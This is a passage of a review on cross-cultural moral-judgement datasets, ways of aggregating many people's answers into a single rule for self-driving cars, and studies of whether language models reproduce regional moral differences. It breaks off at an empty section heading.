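Researchers can compare groups directly only if each group labels the same scenarios. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) introduced UniMoral, a dataset in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Kumar and Jurgens took 16 dilemmas from three psychological tests, had a language model write variants of them and added 200 dilemmas from Reddit. A program translated the English texts, and the team checked the translations by hand. Three people judged every scenario in each language.

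In the longer version of the task, annotators chose between two actions and explained their choice. They then rated from 1 to 5 how well the choice reflected each of four principles (following rules, doing good for the majority, respecting rights and showing good character) and how much factors such as emotion, law and relationships had influenced it. They also completed questionnaires about their moral and cultural values, including the one by Atari and colleagues that measures equality.

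These annotations include much more than those in ETHICS or JETHICS. If Hindi and Russian speakers chose different actions, a researcher could look for differences in their reasons. But equality is not one of the four principles or the listed influences, so anyone counting appeals to it would have to search the annotators' own explanations.

Kumar and Jurgens report that all six language groups rated good character highly, and that Arabic and Hindi speakers also gave high ratings to respecting rights. On the values questionnaire, Spanish speakers put more weight on equality than English speakers did. These results come from fairly few people. The longer task had 194 scenarios with three judgements each, or 582 judgements per language, and each annotator judged seven scenarios, so there were about 83 annotators per language. The stated total of 5,256 judgements for the whole dataset doesn't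 match the figures for each language, which add up to 8,784. Language is also a poor indicator of region, because a Spanish speaker may live in Madrid or in Mexico City.

Across all languages, annotators chose the first and second actions about equally often. Kumar and Jurgens take this as a sign that preferences vary, but if the order of the actions is arbitrary, the same split would appear even if everyone agreed on every scenario, because the preferred action would be listed first about half the time.

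### A human baseline drawn mostly from Europeans

Researchers also use human answers as a standard for judging models, and the people who give those answers can be a narrow group. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 132 people about 20 scenarios in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In a typical scenario, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that took them.

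Each scenario had a basic wording and three variations, and each participant saw only one version of a scenario. One variation spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described suffering vividly, and the last replaced strangers with people close to the participant, such as family. The last variation had the largest effect, raising willingness to break the rule by 12.2 percentage points.

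About 86% of the participants reportedly had a European cultural background, which leaves roughly 18 others. If the researchers divided these people evenly among four versions of a scenario, only four or five read each one, far too few to compare with the Europeans. Sauter and Schirmer merged all the answers into a single "survey respondent" and compared it with 22 language models. People elsewhere may also respond most strongly to family ties, but this sample cannot show whether they do, and a model that matches the merged respondent may be matching mostly European opinion.

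### Rating offensive comments in eight regions

The most detailed evidence about annotators' regions and values comes from a different task, rating offensive language. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues asked each of their 4,309 participants to rate 40 items, mostly social media comments, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each comment has labels from at least three people in each of eight regions, or at least 24 labels in total.

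Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and half relied on their own. Regional differences were smaller among those given the definition but did not disappear, so unclear instructions may explain only part of them.

The researchers also included five items that they considered harmless, and excluded anyone who rated any of them as offensive. One was "Don't be so hard on yourself. Your life will go on." This rule would have excluded careful readers who found that item patronising, as well as careless ones.

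Participants from the Arab region, which includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, gave the highest average rating, 1.19 on a scale that apparently starts at 0. Those from Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (here China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) gave the lowest, 0.80. Western Europe's average was higher than that but lower than the average for the "Indian Cultural Sphere" (India and Singapore). China averaged below 0.6 and India above 1.2, a larger difference than between any two regions. The Chinese figure may partly reflect the participants' ages, since about two-thirds of them were 30 to 50.

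*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same data, reports the ratio of agreement among people within a region to their agreement with outsiders. The ratio was 1.22 in Western Europe, 1.04 in the Indian region and 1.00 in the Sinosphere. Participants from the Sinosphere agreed with one another no more than with people elsewhere, so there is little sign of a shared East Asian view of what is offensive.

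Participants could also answer that they did not understand a comment, and the analysts removed those answers. Western Europeans chose this answer about 6% of the time and people from the Sinosphere about 2%, even though all the comments were in English. People from the Sinosphere probably did not understand more of the comments, so some may have guessed instead of admitting confusion, which would make their labels less reliable.

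### How much values explain

Region accounted for 0.7% of the variation in ratings, country for 2.9%, and differences between individuals for 39.5%. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values matter far more than geography. However, the 39.5% covers every difference between individuals, including how readily they give the highest ratings, so it does not measure the effect of values.

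The researchers measured values with the questionnaire by Atari and colleagues and tested each of its six scores separately. Two of them, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), partly accounted for the regional differences in ratings. The researchers report no significant result for Equality, another of the six.

Individuals differ a great deal in their ratings, but their scores on Care and Purity explain little of the difference. A person who scored one point above their country's average on Care, which runs from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. If Care scores within a country have a standard deviation of one point, which is a generous assumption, Care explains a variance of about 0.14² ≈ 0.02. That is roughly 1% of the total variance in ratings, which is around 1.8 judging by the spread within each region. The effect of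 Purity was smaller, at 0.05 points.

The researchers also argue that a person's own values matter more than their country's norms, because a country's average Care score had no significant effect. But the estimated effect of the country average (0.27) was larger than that of a person's own score (0.14). The country estimate was less certain, probably because there were only 21 countries to compare, so its lack of significance does not show that the effect is small.

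The 0.7% for region comes from a model that does not include moral values. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues do not report the share that region explains after controlling for values, so their results do not show how much of the regional difference remains.

Their data do show how much the values themselves differ by region. The published F statistics, which compare variation between regions with variation within them, convert into shares:

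share = 7F / (7F + 4287)

Equality varied least by region of all six values. Region accounts for about 2% of the variation in Equality scores (F = 13.37), compared with about 5% for Care (F = 34.48) and 25% for Purity (F = 203.55). This is some evidence against the idea that Europeans and Asians differ greatly in how much they value equality, although the study's English requirement may have made its participants more alike than their compatriots are.

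### Insults about appearance

Neither paper analyses insults about appearance separately. The researchers chose 40% of the 4,554 comments because they mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion, 10% for their moral content, and half from comments on which earlier annotators had tended to disagree. Some of the comments probably mock people's weight or looks, but the researchers did not label these separately. The dataset is public, so someone else could label them and compare the ratings by region.

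That study would need to pool many comments, because a region's majority on a single comment may come from only three raters. Davani and colleagues list three comments on which the regions were evenly divided. Majorities in Western Europe and the Sinosphere judged all three inoffensive, while the majority in the Indian region judged two of them offensive. If a region had only three raters, its result could reverse if one person changed their mind.

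Even if people in different regions clearly rated insults differently, we could not infer from this how they want a car to steer. Someone rating a comment can call it harmless, but a machine dilemma requires her to choose a victim. She might find a joke about a man's weight extremely offensive and still want a car to save an athlete instead of him.

### What a dataset has to record

To make bias detectable, the makers of a dataset need to keep each annotator's answer as well as the majority answer. They should store each answer with the annotator's country, first language, age and sex, so that researchers can tell whether an apparent gap between Germany and Japan is really a gap between younger and older annotators. It also helps to know who wrote the scenarios and where the writers live.

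The discarded material matters just as much, because regional differences are most likely to appear in scenarios with low agreement, and answers such as "I do not understand" can show that a question worked badly in one country. The makers should also describe the attention checks and report how many people from each country failed them.

A label also has to come with the exact question, in every language used, and the answer options. The meaning of "Spare the woman" depends on whether the annotator could have asked for equal treatment instead. If the scenario concerns body shape, its description should state build and health separately. A short written reason from the annotator would also help.

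A study that compares groups needs enough people from each group to judge the same scenarios. If 60% of Germans and 40% of Japanese people would choose the same option in a dilemma, a study needs about 95 people from each country for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Researchers can use fewer people per scenario if they pool many similar scenarios, but they then learn only about the average across those scenarios.

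Davani and colleagues did not ask annotators about sexual orientation because it is so sensitive, and they recognise that asking about non-binary gender is unsafe in many countries. They also did not analyse categories that matter only in particular regions, such as caste, so their Indian results do not show whether annotators of different castes judged the same comments differently.

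## How many answers become one machine rule

Even when a dataset keeps every annotator's answer, someone has to choose an aggregation rule to turn those answers into a machine's policy. Two reasonable rules can produce opposite policies from the same answers. Developers can take a majority vote on each case, average many people's preferences into one set of weights, or train a model that preserves the disagreement. Their choice affects how much influence a small region or an unpopular view has.

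### A majority vote on each case

In a majority vote, the most common answer to a case becomes its label, however close the count was.

In an invented example, annotators judge whether a self-driving car should treat a fit and a large pedestrian equally or spare the fit one. In region A, 60% of people choose equal treatment, and in region B 40% do. The developer recruits 80% of the panel from A and 20% from B, which is a milder skew than some real moral datasets have. The share choosing equal treatment is

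0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

and the label is "equal". But the company will sell the car in a market where 40% of people live in A and 60% in B. Reweighting the same answers to match that market gives

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%

and the label becomes "spare the fit", although nobody has changed their mind.

These figures describe a large panel, whereas many datasets have about three annotators per case. If *p* is the share of the (weighted) pool that favours equal treatment, the chance that at least two of three randomly drawn annotators choose it is

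*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

This is about 59% for the original panel and 47% for the reweighted one, so the label is close to a coin toss in both cases. Using 101 annotators would remove much of the noise and change the chances to about 89% and 34%. Having the right mix of people therefore matters more in a larger panel.

### Averaging people's weights

A car could meet far more situations than any survey can cover, so a developer also needs a way to handle cases that nobody has judged. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed predicting how people would vote on them. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, and their method has four steps:

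1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. Each outcome is a list of 23 numbers, such as how many female doctors it involves and whether the characters are passengers.
2. A computer estimates 23 weights for each voter, one per feature.
3. The developer averages the weights over all voters.
4. In an emergency, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest score.

The method is meant only for emergencies that the car has no technical way of avoiding and that the law does not settle.

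The second step needs a model of how weights lead to choices. If β stands for a voter's weights and *x* for an outcome's features, the outcome is worth β·*x* to that voter on average, which is the sum of each feature times its weight. Its worth on any one occasion varies randomly around that average. The voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* with probability

P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(β·(*x* − *z*))

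where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The computer looks for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

Two voters might each give a weight of 1.0 to saving a child and 0.6 to saving an adult. For them, two adults are worth 1.2 and one child 1.0, so each has a Φ(0.2) ≈ 58% chance of saving the adults. A third voter, whose weights are 1.4 and 0.4, would probably save the child. The average weights are about 1.13 for a child and 0.53 for an adult. Two adults are then worth 1.07, slightly less than the child, so the car saves the child even though two of the three voters lean toward saving the adults.

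A large weight here partly reflects consistency, as in Carroll and colleagues' survey, so someone who always clicks according to one simple rule has more influence on the average than someone who hesitates. This is a drawback even for people who may like a rule that gives strong preferences more influence.

Noothigattu and colleagues checked how much averaging distorts the result. In 3,000 test cases, they compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank, among the voters' individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. However, the averaged and individual models both use estimated weights, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know what the real voters would have chosen.

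They also proved that a broad class of voting rules would accept the averaged model's top choice. This result is weaker than it sounds because it applies the voting rules to preferences predicted by the averaged model, which has already replaced the voters' different weights with a single set.

The individual weights are also uncertain. Voters made about 14 choices each on average, too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 features, weights estimated from 30 choices per voter led to the correct group decision 74.6% of the time, and weights estimated from 100 choices did so 88.2% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues believe that much of the noise cancels out over many voters. Averaging should cancel random errors, but it will not remove a bias that many voters share. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of decisions about who should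 receive a kidney, similarly warns that aggregated preferences cannot represent people whose individual models are inaccurate.

### What a minority gets from an average

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging affects a minority. They simplified the problem to two groups, with no disagreement within either group. The minority makes up a share α of the population, and the two groups' weight vectors have equal length but differ by an angle φ. At 90°, for example, the majority might care only about how many people survive, and the minority only about whether the survivors were crossing legally. At 180°, the groups want opposite outcomes in every case.

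To find the average, draw the majority's vector along a horizontal axis. The majority contributes 1 − α along this axis. The minority contributes α cos φ along it and α sin φ at right angles to it. The average therefore lies at an angle ψ from the majority's vector, where

tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

With two features and cases spread evenly over all directions, two vectors lead to different decisions in a share of cases equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. The groups thus disagree in φ/180° of cases. The average departs from the majority's choice in ψ/180° of cases, and each time it matches the minority's choice instead. The minority therefore wins a share ψ/φ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30%, the formula gives:

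| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Angle of the average from the majority | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. The part of its vector that points against the majority's only shortens the average, which doesn't change the decisions. Only the part at right angles to the majority's vector can change the average's direction.

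So far both groups have reported their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues also proved that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can find a report that makes the average equal to its own true weights. In the 90° example, people who care only about the number of survivors would pretend to have some preference for saving jaywalkers. Tilting their vector by about 25° in that direction would exactly cancel the minority's influence. If the groups reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. An equilibrium exists only if

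φ < 180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

which is about 155° for a minority of 30%. Above that angle, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

This strategic behaviour requires people to know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Few Moral Machine visitors can have believed they were programming a car, so they had little reason to misreport their views. They would have more reason if carmakers announced that they would follow the answers. The result about honest groups is more worrying for existing data.

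If a developer uses the median of each weight, the majority's value always wins because more than half of people hold it. Feffer and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, in which the developer uses the weights of one randomly chosen person. A minority of 30% then gets its way 30% of the time on average, and nobody gains by lying about their weights, but the outcome depends heavily on chance.

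In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) found a fixed rule that treats minorities better. It averages the directions of everyone's vectors by choosing the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to them, weighted by population. With two groups, the average is at ψ = αφ, so a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes at every angle in the table.

For more than two groups, the proven guarantee is weaker. If the cases are evenly spread, a group that makes up a share α of the population agrees with the machine in at least that share of all comparisons, including undisputed ones. This standard is easy to meet, since under ordinary averaging a minority of 30% at 90° from the majority already agrees with the machine in 63% of comparisons.

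The method of averaging may matter little if people's weights are similar. Baharav and colleagues compared 137 sets of weights based on Moral Machine data and found that they differed by only 21° on average and 54° at most. The two kinds of average were 0.03° apart. But Moral Machine had far more than 137 visitors, so each set presumably combines many people's answers, which would hide disagreement among those people.

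When the researchers then kept only the two features that brought out the most disagreement, the average angle rose to 80°. The worst-off voter got 0.4 times a proportional share of agreement under ordinary averaging and 1.9 times when the researchers averaged directions. Even with the better method, that voter agreed with the rule in only about 1.4% of comparisons, because a proportional share for one of 137 equal voters is less than 1%.

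### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also avoid reducing the answers to one verdict. The models in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) predict the probability that a respondent will save the characters on the left side of a Moral Machine dilemma. If 56 of 100 people choose equal treatment, a model trained on the individual answers can learn the best prediction for that case, 0.56.

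A single probability does not show whether everyone is torn or whether two camps are each certain. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, tried to capture this difference by giving each respondent separate weights. Their model first translates characters into more general features, so that an old man counts as both male and old. It then adds up the weighted features of each outcome and calculates the chance that the respondent swerves:

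P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

Here U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course. The model also assumes that people's weights follow a bell-shaped distribution around the average for their group, such as a country. It estimates that average, how much each weight varies between people, and which weights tend to go together.

The model learns about the group from everyone, so it can make better guesses about someone who has answered only a few questions. The researchers gave it eight of each respondent's answers and tested it on the other five. It predicted those answers better than three simpler models, including one that treated every respondent separately. American visitors also took longer over cases where the model put their chance of swerving near 50%, which suggests that it captures some real hesitation. But eight answers provide little information about an unusual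 person, so the model will tend to pull its estimate of their weights towards the group's average.

The spread of the weights could help distinguish a group that ignores body shape from one split between two opposing camps. Both have an average weight near zero, but only the divided group has a wide spread. A bell curve describes the divided group poorly because it places most people in the middle, where nobody is. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a mixture of models, which could represent each camp separately, but leave open how to turn the mixture into decisions. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do not address aggregation.

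A car could choose between people's answers at random, giving each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. In the invented example, it would treat pedestrians equally in 56% of such emergencies and spare the fit one in the rest. This gives both views some influence, but two identical accidents could end differently by chance.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) takes another approach. It treats models of whole countries as voters and applies rules meant to give each a fair share of influence over 100 rounds of decisions. Taking turns makes sense when a group that loses one decision can win a later one, but with accidents it could mean that a pedestrian dies because her side won the previous dispute. According to the paper, its results do not show that such models are fit for use.

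### What each remedy costs

*Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) uses a distinction between changing the preferences that enter a procedure and changing its result. Reweighting changes the preferences that enter, and it reduces precision. If the invented panel had 80 people from region A and 20 from region B, each person from B would have to count six times as much as each person from A. The reweighted figure of 48% would then be about as precise as one from a balanced sample of 50 people, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. The developer would need to recruit more people from B to be confident that the label should change.

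Reweighting by region also does little for a minority spread across all regions. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) asked people how to judge a job-matching system. The 89% of participants in the two largest clusters cared only about performance measures, while those in the smaller clusters were generally concerned with fairness. If every region had the same mix of these people, no regional reweighting would give the minority more influence.

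With separate regional models, cars in A would treat the two pedestrians equally and cars in B would spare the fit one. Each policy would go against the wishes of 40% of local people. A single rule would go against the wishes of 48% of people in the combined market, so regional models bring a modest gain. But a large pedestrian would lose equal treatment by crossing from A into B, and someone would have to decide where the borders between moral regions lie.

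Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, add that regional models could build local prejudices into cars. If people in some culture value members of an ethnic minority less, cars that follow local preferences will too. Designers can leave ethnicity out of the survey, but they are then making an ethical choice of their own, not just following the public. (Whether a majority's view has any moral authority is a separate question.)

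Another option is to let each group veto rules that most of its members reject. In the example, region A would veto "spare the fit" and region B would veto "equal". With both rules vetoed, the car would need a default, such as staying on course, and whoever chose the default would in effect decide the case. More groups would make deadlock more likely. The outcome would also depend on how the developer defined the groups, because a veto for large people would protect those whom "spare the fit" puts at risk, while a veto for region B would let its majority block that protection.

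Keeping the whole distribution discards the least information, but it postpones the decision and is hard to use in an emergency. Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights in advance because a car cannot run millions of individual models in a split second.

### When the question lacked an equality answer

None of these remedies can recover an answer that people had no chance to give. Suppose that in two more regions, C and D, everyone must choose between sparing the young and sparing the old, and 75% spare the young. In region C, 90% of people would have chosen equal treatment if the survey had offered it, while in region D nobody would have. The recorded answers are identical, so any procedure that uses only these answers, including reweighting, regional models and stored distributions, must give both regions the same result. A veto cannot help if the developer has to infer from these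 answers which rules people reject.

Real respondents can behave like those in region C. In Bigman and Gray's randomised experiment, most people chose to save women when they had to favour one sex, but almost everyone chose equal treatment when they could. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) points to a similar problem in elections, where a confusing ballot may lead to an unjust outcome because some voters have trouble reporting their votes. It suggests that a different aggregation rule can correct some errors in recorded preferences. But a forced choice may leave no record that a respondent preferred equal treatment.

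Averaging can override a wish for equal treatment even when people's answers reveal it. If 60% of voters ignore body shape, giving fitness a weight of zero, and the other 40% give it a weight of 0.5, the average is 0.2. Because this is above zero, the car will save the fit person whenever body shape is the only difference. The method treats the 60% as having no opinion, when their opinion may be that body shape should not count.

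Adding an equal-treatment option produces better data but makes aggregation harder, because different voting rules can pick different winners when there are three options. Suppose 40% of people want to spare the young, 35% want equal treatment and 25% want to spare the old. Sparing the young gets the most votes. But if everyone who wants to spare the old prefers equal treatment to sparing the young, equal treatment would win a direct vote between those two options by 60% to 40%. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no aggregation rule can satisfy a small set of reasonable fairness criteria all at once. The developer would therefore still have to choose and defend a rule, even with a better questionnaire.

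A developer could instead first ask people which features a car may consider, then estimate weights only for those. If 60% wanted the car to ignore body shape, a majority vote would remove that feature before any averaging. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives. Their four steps cannot settle this, because the researchers choose the features before anyone votes.

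## Do trained models reproduce regional differences?

A language model can answer a machine dilemma even if nobody has given it a rule for such cases. Its training text contains many moral opinions, and developers then tune it further, often on human labels. Researchers have found that models answer differently when the question is in Chinese instead of German, or when the prompt tells them to answer as a Japanese person, but these changes seldom match the differences between human respondents.

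### How researchers compare a model with a region

The researcher first describes each dilemma in words and then needs some way to indicate a region. The prompt, which is the text given to the model, can be in a local language, name a country or assign a persona ("You are Japanese"). Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the researcher either asks the same question many times or turns the randomness off and asks many different questions. The model's choices then yield AMCEs, just as visitors' clicks do, and a single number measures how far they are from the human ones:

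D = √(Σ(*m* − *h*)²)

Here *m* is the model's AMCE on a factor, *h* is the human AMCE, and the sum runs over all factors. If people have AMCEs of 0.5 for age and 0.3 for status, and a model has 0.9 and 0, then D = √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5.

A model with no preferences can score well on this distance. In the 2024 test by Vida and colleagues, one small model, MPT 30B-Chat, in effect chose at random. Its average error was 0.319, almost as low as the best model's 0.299 and less than half of the 0.672 for Llama 3 70B, which had strong preferences. This error equals D divided by 3 (the square root of the number of factors), so a model that chooses at random has a D of about 1 on the nine factors, and any model with a higher D matches people less well than random choice does.

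### Asking in another language

Vida and colleagues tested models in the Moral Machine's ten languages, and the languages did not fall into the human clusters for any model. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave less weight to youth and status in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean than in the other languages, which resembles the Eastern cluster, although its result for age was very uncertain. Two versions of Llama 3 gave them more weight in those four languages. For nearly all the models, body shape did not affect the choice.

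Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models in 107 languages. They wrote 460 dilemmas covering age, sex, fitness, status, species and number of lives. They translated these with Google Translate and presented the two parties in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. Each prompt ended with the start of an answer, "it should save...", so that the model would complete the sentence instead of refusing.

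Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, were less than 0.6 from the human answers. That is a poor result, because a model that chose at random would be at most about 0.5 away, closer than at least 16 of the 19 models. The random model's distance is that small because Jin and colleagues compared the shares of cases in which each preference won, and a gap between two shares is half the gap between the corresponding AMCEs.

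The models furthest from the human answers mostly had the same preferences as people but applied them too rigidly. GPT-4o mini, the furthest of all, saved humans over pets every time. These models also favoured women, the young and people of high status much more than human respondents did. A model's overall distance from the human answers correlated most strongly with its preference on sex (0.87), followed by age (0.69) and fitness (0.68).

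The overall results do not follow the regional difference in the human data, although one of the paper's examples resembles it. In that example, a reply in German saves a boy because he has his whole life ahead of him, and a reply in Chinese saves an elderly man because of his experience and contribution to society. When the researchers grouped languages by the answers of Llama 3.1 70B, the groups did not separate European languages from Asian ones. English and Chinese were in one group, German and Italian in another, and Hungarian and Kazakh in a third, where the model had almost no preference between fit and less fit people.

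Some mismatch comes from the method, because a model receives the same Spanish prompt whether researchers are comparing it with Spain or with Mexico, which the Moral Machine put in different clusters. Jin and colleagues matched languages to countries by numbers of speakers, and acknowledge that this makes conclusions about individual countries imprecise.

Rewording a dilemma can also change a model's choice. In a smaller test with two models and 14 languages, at least four of five paraphrases led to the same choice in 75.9% of cases.

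Comparing the two studies suggests that wording can matter much more than this. Llama 3 70B was among the most human-like models in Jin and colleagues' study but the least human-like in Vida and colleagues' study, where it preferred to save pets, smaller groups, passengers and people of low status. Most Moral Machine visitors preferred the opposite on all four. Vida and colleagues described who would be run over in each of two scenarios and told the model to choose a scenario by typing its number. If the model instead typed the number of the group to save, its preferences would appear reversed in this way. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it would be worth ruling out before concluding that the model prefers saving pets to saving people.

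### Asking as someone from another culture

Kim and colleagues instead wrote their prompts in English and assigned personas from ten Western and ten Eastern nationalities. They gave 10,000 dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model. The table shows how far each model's answers were from those of the corresponding group of people on the nine factors.

| Model | No persona, against everyone | Western personas, against Western respondents | Eastern personas, against Eastern respondents |
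|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.852 | 0.837 | 0.717 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.015 | 0.783 | 0.694 |
| Llama 2 | 1.225 | 1.095 | 1.180 |

The two GPT models appear to imitate Eastern respondents better than Western ones. However, Eastern respondents had weaker preferences on age and status, so any model with weak preferences would also be closer to them, regardless of what it had learned about Asia. A better test would give a model an Eastern persona and then a Western one, and check whether its answers under the Eastern persona are closer to those of Eastern respondents.

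Conservative and progressive visitors to the Moral Machine answered very similarly, but GPT-4o's answers under conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart. The largest change was on status, where the progressive persona reversed the model's usual preference for people of high status. These answers seem to reflect a stereotype of progressives, and the model's answers under a Japanese persona might reflect a stereotype too. Most personas also changed the answers of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, often towards saving fit people over large people and the old over the young, regardless of the persona.

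Münker (2025) raises the opposite concern in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, that personas change models' answers too little. Münker gave six openly available models Atari and colleagues' questionnaire on moral values. Each model answered the 36 questions 50 times for each of 19 cultures. He concludes that models "systematically homogenize moral diversity", meaning their answers vary less between cultures than people's do.

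The models differed in how much culture affected their answers. Mistral 7B gave statistically indistinguishable answers across cultures on 34 of the 36 questions, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only two. The 7B Qwen model was also the closest to the human answers overall, and its larger version did worse. A significant difference between personas shows that a model changes its answers, but not that it changes them in the right direction. All six models did especially badly on Japan, though the size of their errors is hard to interpret because one reported average difference is 4.335, and the largest possible difference on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4.

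These overall figures combine equality with five other values. In Münker's human data, cultures differ most on authority, loyalty and purity. Equality also varied least by region in the study of offensive comments, so flattening regional differences may lose the least information on equality.

### Robots in four countries

Ng and Kasneci asked whom a robot should help first, rather than whom a car should spare. They wrote nine scenarios that varied the number of people, their age or their status. In one, a hotel robot can evacuate either three wheelchair users or one. In another, a robot must give a rehabilitation session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, using English to represent the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They used four types of prompt and ran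 each combination 100 times, which produced 57,600 decisions.

They then checked whether a model ranked the four countries in the same order as the Moral Machine's rescaled country scores. Their measure, Kendall's τ, compares all six pairs of countries:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

People in the United States have the strongest preference for sparing more lives, followed by people in Mexico, China and Japan. Suppose a model helps the larger group 90 times out of 100 in English, 80 in Spanish, 85 in Chinese and 60 in Japanese. Five of the six country pairs match the human order and one (Mexico and China) is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. If the model always helps the larger group in every language, all six pairs are tied and τ is zero.

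Across all the tests, τ was 0.086, close to no relationship. Mistral Large did best, at 0.315, and the other three models were between −0.051 and 0.069. On age, Mistral's answers mostly followed the human order in 85% of cases, compared with 27% for GPT-4o and Gemini. On status, the overall τ was 0.004. In English, DeepSeek R1 helped the higher-status person 3% of the time and Gemini 90%, so the choice of model would matter more to a homeless patient than the country he was in. On numbers, GPT-4o showed no usable difference between countries in 83% of cases.

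Ng and Kasneci report that the models were calibrated nearly twice as well for the two Western languages as for Chinese and Japanese. By this they mean that a model's answers followed the human order *and* leaned the same way as people do. About 31% of the English cases and 32% of the Spanish ones met this standard, against 19% for Chinese and 17% for Japanese. But the standard is harder to meet for China and Japan, whose human scores are the lowest of the four. To meet it, a model must favour the young less in Japanese than in English or Spanish, but still in at least half of its answers. If we count only whether the order was mostly right, the published figures give 39% for English, 40% for Spanish, 37% for Chinese and 44% for Japanese, and the Western advantage disappears. (None of the four countries is in Europe, so the result would not be a contrast between Europe and Asia in any case.)

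Four types of prompt gave these results:

| Prompt | τ |
|---|---|
| Scenario only | 0.051 |
| Adds the country | 0.051 |
| Adds an instruction to reason step by step | −0.079 |
| Also adds examples of the country's tendencies | 0.319 |

The examples helped most, but the researchers had written them to agree with the country scores, so the improvement may partly come from models following cues in the examples. Ng and Kasneci doubt this because the effect was uneven. With the examples, the share of cases that followed the human order rose from 31% to 81% on status but fell from 46% to 25% on numbers.

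The larger group, the younger person or the higher-status person was also always the first option. Ng and Kasneci checked for a bias towards first options by lowering all the scores by the same amount. Little changed, because subtracting the same amount from every country's score leaves the countries in almost the same order. The check would not detect a model that favours first options more in English than in Japanese.

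### Newer and larger models

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how acceptable people in a named society would find 150 scenarios of everyday behaviour, such as laughing, kissing or reading a newspaper in various situations. They compared each model's predictions with ratings by 25,422 people in 90 societies.

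The models predicted differences between societies that were on average only 43% to 49% as large as the real ones. They were also often wrong about which societies were stricter, with an average correlation between predicted and actual ratings of only 0.23 to 0.33. These errors are separate, because a model could rank every society correctly and still understate the differences between them. Within each society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so the understated differences are not simply due to the models avoiding extreme ratings.

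When the prompt named no society, three of the four models made predictions closest to the ones they made for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States was second closest. But these predictions were not especially close to Americans' actual answers. The models seem to default to a partly wrong estimate of American norms.

The human sample was about 70% students and did not represent whole populations. Eriksson and colleagues found that students and full samples gave almost identical national averages, so this is a smaller concern. The study is good evidence that fairly recent models still understate cultural differences, but it included no machine dilemmas.

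*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Larger models were closer to the worldwide human average. The distance from that average, D, shrinks in proportion to *S*^(−0.10), where *S* is model size, so a model ten times larger is about 21% closer.

A model can move closer to the world average while moving further from a particular region. Suppose the AMCE for saving more lives is 0.50 worldwide and 0.30 in one country. If a model's AMCE rises from 0.35 to 0.48, its distance from the world average falls from 0.15 to 0.02, but its distance from that country rises from 0.05 to 0.18. Takemoto's result therefore does not show that larger models reproduce regional differences better, and it may even be a sign that they flatten those differences.

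### Training text, tuning or the prompt

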